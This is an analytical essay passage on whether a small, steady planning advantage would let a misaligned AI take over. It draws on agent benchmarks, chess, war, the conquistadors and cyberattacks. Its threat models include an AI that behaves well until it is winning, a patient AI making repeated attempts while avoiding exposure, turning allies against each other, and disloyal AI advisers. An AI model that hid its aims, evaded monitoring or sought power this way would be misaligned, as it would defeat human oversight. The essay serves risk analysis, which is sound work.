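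Agents can also complete long chains of actions in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models had taken over a well-protected simulated company network on their own, although nobody was actively defending it.

### Real work

Most of these tests are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points to limitations that METR listed in its original paper. None of its tasks involved other agents, who might cooperate or compete, and very few punished a single mistake. Other agents and penalties for single mistakes are both central to a struggle for power, where an opponent will respond to whatever the AI does.

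METR's November update added tasks that need more judgement, and the models did worse on them. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and good judgement is much harder to reward this way.

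AI companies' internal results show rapid progress but differ greatly from benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for agents working on the company's own research.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long. The agents managed 35%, either because they are better at recovering from mistakes than Ord's model assumed or because some tasks are much easier than others. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

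Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, was 4 hours. Part of the gap exists because METR times people new to a task, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the rest reflects how messy real work is.

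Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

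These faults matter more to the steady-advantage argument than occasional slips do. Lookahead helps only if a planner compares several options, and replanning helps only if it can tell that its current plan is poor. An agent that settles for its first idea and overrates the result will plan ahead and replan poorly, however many steps it can complete without an error.

### When to make a new plan

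Someone in an online discussion of AI takeover suggested that an AI would behave like a chess engine, which may pursue one goal on this move and a completely different one on the next. People need a simple strategy they can coordinate around, whereas an AI might follow a thousand plans at once. The writer 1a3orn objected that this assumes planning takes AI agents little effort. Language models are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when plans go wrong, so the first AIs capable of posing a threat might plan less than people do, and less well.

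*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this objection. The researchers had a language model play two games: finding a way through a network it could only partly see, and Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft where players gather materials and make tools. They varied how often the model was told to write a new plan, from before every move, to every second, fourth or eighth move and so on, to never.

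In both games, replanning at an intermediate frequency worked best. A new plan helps when circumstances have changed, but it may also be worse than the old one. An agent that replans constantly can switch back and forth between goals and retrace its steps. In the control problems that Yu and colleagues studied, replanning at every step did no harm because the controller always found the best plan given the information it had. A planner that makes mistakes has to balance the benefit of using new information against the risk of abandoning a good plan.

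Paglieri and colleagues then showed that an agent can learn this balance. They trained a smaller model on examples of play that included written plans, then let it improve through trial and error in Crafter. It learned to make a plan, follow it and replan when necessary, and it did better than a model trained in the same way without plans. When people wrote its plans, it could collect diamonds, the game's final goal, which it couldn't do alone. Language models can therefore learn to plan better, at least where they can practise.

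### Would careless work sink a long plan?

A takeover offers much less chance to practice. The blogger titotal, who played Stockfish at odds, argues that an early human-level AI would fail at one for this reason. Its plan would need many steps and depend on many unpredictable people, and it would have no data to learn from for some steps, such as running a secret worldwide conspiracy. If a plan had 20 essential steps and the AI got each right 90% of the time, it would succeed about 12% of the time.

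Another critic worries about agents that try to look successful instead of succeeding. The critic cites Elizabeth Holmes, who kept up a complex deception about her blood-testing company for years but never had a working product. An AI that equipped a robot army this way could end up with robots that don't work, despite impressive paperwork.

One reply is that the cause of the carelessness matters. An AI that can't do better will probably fail at a takeover too. But an AI that cuts corners because its training rewarded work that looked good to people might be much more careful when pursuing a goal of its own. The person making this argument thinks today's models are somewhere between the two. If so, carelessness on ordinary jobs may exaggerate how badly an AI would carry out its own plan.

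The more common reply is that these faults are shrinking. METR's original paper compared failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions, though agents still struggled without clear feedback. By November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* found that Claude Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or made-up facts, and were harder to describe. Asked to start a business that needed only 20 minutes of its owner's time a month, the model considered 22 ideas. It chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This looks very different from settling for a first idea, although producing a first issue is much easier than keeping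 subscribers for a year.

Agents may still have trouble making steady progress on one hard problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training more than 20 times faster, and each recent 1% improvement had required an estimated $2,500 of labour. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The best two sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%, and two others made no real progress.

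METR estimated that the agents were better value than people on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best agent, but worse on larger ones. This counts against the steady-advantage argument, which depends on an edge that lasts as the work continues. However, METR stresses that the cost of human work is very uncertain, and newer models could change the result.

An AI that knew its own weaknesses could put off the steps it was likely to get wrong until it, or a successor that shared its aims, could do them well. Waiting would greatly weaken titotal's objection. But it would also give other AIs time to improve, so the AI that waited might lose its lead.

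## Rivals that adapt, use AI themselves and allow few attempts

An AI that waits until it can plan better gives its rival the same time to prepare. In the simple models, the weaker side lost slightly more rounds than it won and did nothing in response. A real rival can copy the AI's methods, use AI of its own or look for allies, and it may allow the AI only one serious attempt.

### One contest or many rounds

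In the discussion of titotal's chess experiment, the sceptic who thought greater intelligence might not decide a single struggle for world domination compared that struggle to a contest to predict the weather a year from now. Another reader replied that a cleverer forecaster would at least be much better at predicting the weather two days ahead. The sceptic answered that predicting tomorrow's weather would score no points in this contest.

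A small edge in each round helps little when a contest has few rounds. A side with a 52% chance of winning each round wins a best-of-five contest about 54% of the time. Even a 60% chance in each round raises that to only about 68%.

Supporters of the steady-advantage argument can reply that one struggle contains many smaller rounds. An election campaign lasts hundreds of days, and each side can win or lose votes on any of them. Whether that helps the better side depends on how long its gains last. Suppose a fraction φ of any lead survives from one day to the next. Then even a very long campaign favours the better side only as much as a contest with this many rounds in which gains are permanent:

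$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

If 90% of a lead survives each day, the campaign is equivalent to 19 rounds, and a side with a daily edge of four points is ahead on election day 57% of the time. If 99% survives, the campaign is equivalent to 199 rounds, and that side is ahead 71% of the time. If nothing survives, only the last day counts, as in the sceptic's weather game. The objection is therefore strong where gains fade quickly, as they often do in public opinion, but much weaker where they last, as money and factories do.

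The sceptic also argued that sturdy plans depend on resources, and this point is harder to answer. Nobody can control events exactly, so a practical plan needs a wide margin for error, and planners with fewer resources have less margin. An AI that starts with very little would therefore have fewer sturdy plans to choose from than the government it is trying to defeat.

### Waiting without getting caught

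The other common reply is that the AI could be patient. One reader asked why an AI that couldn't win a direct conflict wouldn't just wait until it could. Another expected any capable AI to behave well until it was already winning. On this view, a rival may get no early warning, and the AI chooses when the one contest that matters begins.

titotal doubts that an AI could prepare so quietly. In his view, any plan for world domination would include steps that nobody can calculate in advance, so the AI would have to learn by trial and error. That takes longer, gives bad luck more chances to ruin the plan and lets people notice what is going on, especially if they are looking for it. A critic replied that the experiments might add only a few months, and that the monitoring titotal was counting on didn't exist. The critic added that people often get results they can't compute. Someone who sets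 off a bomb can't say where each atom will end up, but can be confident of the damage.

A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and exposes the AI with probability d. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing, and the AI tries again. The chance that the AI succeeds before anyone catches it is

$$\frac{s}{s+d}$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of exposing the AI, the AI has an even chance of succeeding before it is exposed, although 96% of its attempts achieve nothing. If each attempt is nine times as likely to expose the AI as to succeed, the AI's overall chance is 10%. Unnoticed failures only delay the AI, so a patient AI can use plans that rarely work, as long as they also rarely attract attention. Better monitoring and better defences help equally, because doubling the chance of exposure per attempt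 reduces the AI's overall chance by exactly as much as halving the chance of success per attempt.

The model assumes that people who catch an AI will stop it. The critic doubted this too, citing the response to covid as a case of a society failing to take sensible measures against a serious threat. The model also assumes that the AI makes one attempt at a time. Pursuing many plans at once, perhaps one for each country, would be faster, but one exposed plan could alert every country to the others.

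### Who the AI is really up against

Barak and Edelman argue that a misaligned AI would have to overpower the people of its own time, who would have AI systems working for them as engineers, hackers and analysts. They therefore think the right comparison is between an AI that pursues its own long-term goals and people assisted by AIs that have only short-term goals, rather than unaided people.

A takeover therefore requires more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. It also requires that only AIs of that kind can be powerful in several key areas, so that any country or company relying on short-term AI would fall far behind. Barak and Edelman think this is unlikely. Developers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system and use them for short-term tasks. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a much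 simpler one. Barak and Edelman expect defenders to use AI to monitor other AIs and to write far more software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security.

Grace (2022) makes the same comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, using an example from art. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. Grace thinks an agent might still have an advantage because people may have no equivalent tool, because it can fit every part of a task to the final goal, and because it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool.

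Grace compares the last advantage to being good at mental arithmetic. It helps someone buy cheaper groceries, because getting out a calculator for every item isn't worth the trouble, but it hardly helps with a large financial decision, where taking a minute to use a calculator is worthwhile. She therefore expects agents to do best at quick exchanges and in rapidly changing situations, while people with tools might keep up on large, important tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because the steady-advantage argument is about contests made up of thousands of quick decisions, where she expects agents to have the clearest lead.

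She also questions how much one clever AI could do alone. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people share and accumulate discoveries. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the same technology, rather than technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. A slightly superhuman AI would probably sell its work like everyone else, and the income might go to its owners.

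This argument is good when applied to a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person, but much weaker when applied to millions of copies working together. Grace accepts this, writing that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. She treats it as an open question how much AI labour there will be and how much of it will serve the AIs' own goals.

Both arguments also depend on the AI assistants staying loyal. A government that relied on copies of the same model it was fighting might find that its advisers sided with the enemy. Grace expects distrust of such assistants to push people towards less independent tools where these perform almost as well. Where they perform much worse, a cautious government would have to accept the worse adviser or risk betrayal.

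### Two amateurs and three computers

In freestyle chess, the best-known test of people with machines against machines alone, players could consult any computer they liked. For some years, a person working with a computer seemed to be the strongest way to play. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398 on the American scale, used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Using the machines well apparently mattered more than being good at chess.

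Kenneth Regan, who had helped develop ratings based on the quality of a player's moves, later compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with a similar number by computers playing alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he checked both against Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched the engine's choices most often, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. The teams were therefore at least close to the best machines, but the size of any advantage depends on the measure.

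Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major chess tournament for teams of humans and computers seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans would be superfluous. For a while, the human's main job had been to decide which program to trust when several disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now does that too.

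avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passes on Branwen's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years in any field before the person becomes a liability. A reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and no hidden information. Branwen replied that the people who had used freestyle chess to predict a future of human–machine partnership should then not have generalised from it either. He is right about the inconsistency, but that leaves both predictions with little support from chess.

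A defender also only needs to avoid losing, not to improve on the machine, and having the same tools as its opponent helps a great deal with that. In the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players can consult engines, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to a news story summarized on Slashdot. Some of the rest were decided by human error.

So many draws make it much harder for the better player to get ahead. Suppose one player wins two games for every one she loses. Without draws, she needs about 13 games for a 90% chance of being ahead. If seven games in eight are draws, she needs about 140. People can still contribute. A player in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes surprising the reigning Russian champion with a new human idea on move 12. But when both sides use strong engines, such ideas usually aren't enough to win.

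### When people make the AI worse

Experiments on other kinds of work are less encouraging about people assisted by AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

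The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments in the review shows both effects, using the same design for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
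|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision, so poor judgement about when to trust the AI directly affected the result.

If the two firms in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment depended on spotting fake reviews, the all-AI firm would be right four more times in every hundred, the same edge as the umbrella firm's. If they depended on identifying birds, the firm with people in it would be right 17 more times in every hundred. The experiments therefore can't settle whether assisted people could compete with an AI, because that depends on whether people or AI are better at strategy, which is what the two sides disagree about. But they suggest that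 a government whose leaders insisted on the final say in everything would lose some of the benefit of its own AI.

The same pattern holds for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

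Teams of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, though the comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier evidence that where AI is already stronger at a decision, adding a person has repeatedly made the result worse unless somebody designed the collaboration carefully. A defender could leave fast, measurable work to AI and keep people for choosing goals and checking loyalty. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and none of the research covers a contest that lasts for years.

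### Wars of endurance

Wars provide many examples of contests in which the loser tried hard not to lose. The historian Cathal Nolan argues in *The Allure of Battle* (2017) that endurance, rather than brilliant battles, has usually decided wars between major powers. Hannibal destroyed a much larger Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, in perhaps the most admired battle in history, but Rome raised new armies and won the war. Napoleon and the German commanders of both world wars also won spectacular early victories, then lost to enemies who could replace their losses for longer.

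In Nolan's account, brilliance was neither necessary nor sufficient for victory, and small losses repeated over years decided the outcome. This supports part of the steady-advantage argument, but the side that lasted usually had more people, money and industry rather than better foresight. An AI that began with few resources would therefore be at a disadvantage in a long conflict, as Hannibal was against Rome.

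In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more in modern battle than the size of those forces or how advanced their weapons are. Skilful armies spread out, use cover, coordinate infantry with artillery and tanks, and keep reserves well behind the front. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines after years of stalemate, with no great advantage in numbers or technology. In July 1944, British forces with far more tanks and aircraft failed to break through a deep German defence in Normandy.

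Biddle's examples suggest that an edge in execution can last for decades after the methods behind it are widely known. These methods date from the First World War, but many armies still can't apply them, because they require training and trust in junior officers that some governments won't allow. An AI might keep an edge over a government for similar reasons, if officials understood its methods but couldn't act as quickly or delegate as much. Yet Germany lost both of the wars in these examples. Its skill helped it greatly in individual battles but wasn't enough to defeat coalitions with much larger resources.

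### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases in which a small force overcame a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in less than ten years. Kokotajlo argues that they succeeded through moderately better technology, experience and political cunning, so an AI might not need to be vastly more powerful than its rivals either.

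Historians have two main objections. The first is that the Spanish depended heavily on local allies, which Matthew Restall stresses in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The second is that disease greatly helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached the capital before the siege and killed the emperor along with much of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro encountered.

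Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese case well, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same illnesses for centuries. But Albuquerque captured ports rather than empires, and his successors never fully controlled the region's trade. The Spanish cases also look more impressive because people remember the expeditions that worked. Of about 300 Spaniards who marched into Florida in 1528, four survived.

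The objection about allies can also support Kokotajlo. Cortés had few resources, but he gained an army by taking Tlaxcala's side in its existing quarrel with the Aztecs. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, he lost hundreds of men, but he survived and continued his campaign because Tlaxcala took him in. An AI could try something similar with governments or companies that wanted to defeat each other. It would still depend on its allies for a long time, and unlike the Aztecs, who had no warning about Cortés, people have spent decades discussing what an AI might want.

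### Faster, cheaper and more persistent

Computer security may be the closest thing to a live test of steady advantage when attackers use AI. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and able to attack at a larger scale for less money. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The agency said AI hasn't made established security practices obsolete but leaves organisations that neglect the basics less room for error.

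The NCSC's annual report, which covers the year to August 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. The agency's head blamed years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections.

Persistence can do a lot of harm even if no attempt is cleverer than the last. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 63% chance in 1,000. But a defender who makes each attempt ten times less likely to work cuts that 63% to about 10%. The agency's reports suggest that established methods would help defenders do this, and that many organisations haven't applied them.

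The attackers in these reports were people using AI, so the reports are evidence about AI-assisted people on both sides, not about an AI acting for itself. The threat may also be changing fast. A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good security practice helps against familiar attacks but may help less against an AI that finds new weaknesses by itself.

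The November report also shows how quickly attackers adopt tools made for defenders. Some were using software designed to help organisations test their own defences, combined with cheap AI models that anyone can download.

### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

A leader's gains compound if it can reinvest them, but its rivals can copy what it does. A simple model combines the two effects. Let L be the natural logarithm of the leader's resources divided by a follower's, let g be the extra growth the leader gets each year from better decisions, and let c be the share of the gap that the follower closes each year by copying. Then

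$$\frac{dL}{dt} = g - cL$$

The lead, L, grows at first, but the further ahead the leader gets, the more there is to copy. The lead stops growing when it reaches g/c. The table shows the size of that lead.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Final lead, growing 10 points faster | Final lead, growing 50 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 5% | 7.4 times | About 22,000 times |
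| 20% | 1.6 times | 12 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |

If the leader's edge is only a few percentage points, rivals can keep it from pulling far ahead even by copying its methods slowly. This is the main weakness of a small, steady advantage, and neither better lookahead nor sturdier plans remove it. To pull far ahead, the leader has to keep its methods secret, rely on methods that others find hard to use, as in Biddle's armies, or improve much faster than its rivals can copy.

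The result changes if a larger lead also makes the leader grow faster. An AI that spent its gains on AI research might improve its own decisions this way. If each unit of L adds r to the yearly growth advantage, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = g + (r-c)L$$

When r is greater than c, the lead grows without limit and keeps accelerating, however small g was at the start. When r is smaller than c, the lead levels off as before, but at a higher level. Grace's warning about feedback loops applies here. Technology has long helped to improve technology, so the existence of a loop doesn't show that it is fast enough to outpace imitation.

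Grace also separates two easily confused claims. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control, even from a rival that starts with more of everything else. The first effect initially favours people, who own nearly all the world's money, land and weapons. Grace knows of no reason to assume that a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh those other advantages. The r in the model could come from existing control or from greater intelligence, but an AI that started small would need it to come from intelligence.

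Rivals are even harder to defeat when they form a coalition. A leader three times as strong as each of five rivals can defeat any one of them, but it holds only three-eighths of the total strength and would lose to all five together. To win, it has to be stronger than each rival by a factor larger than the number of rivals that unite. But the members of a coalition have to agree on the threat and share the burden of opposing it, and each may hope that the others will do the fighting. Grace expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do. An AI could also offer some members more than the coalition does, as Cortés did with Tlaxcala.
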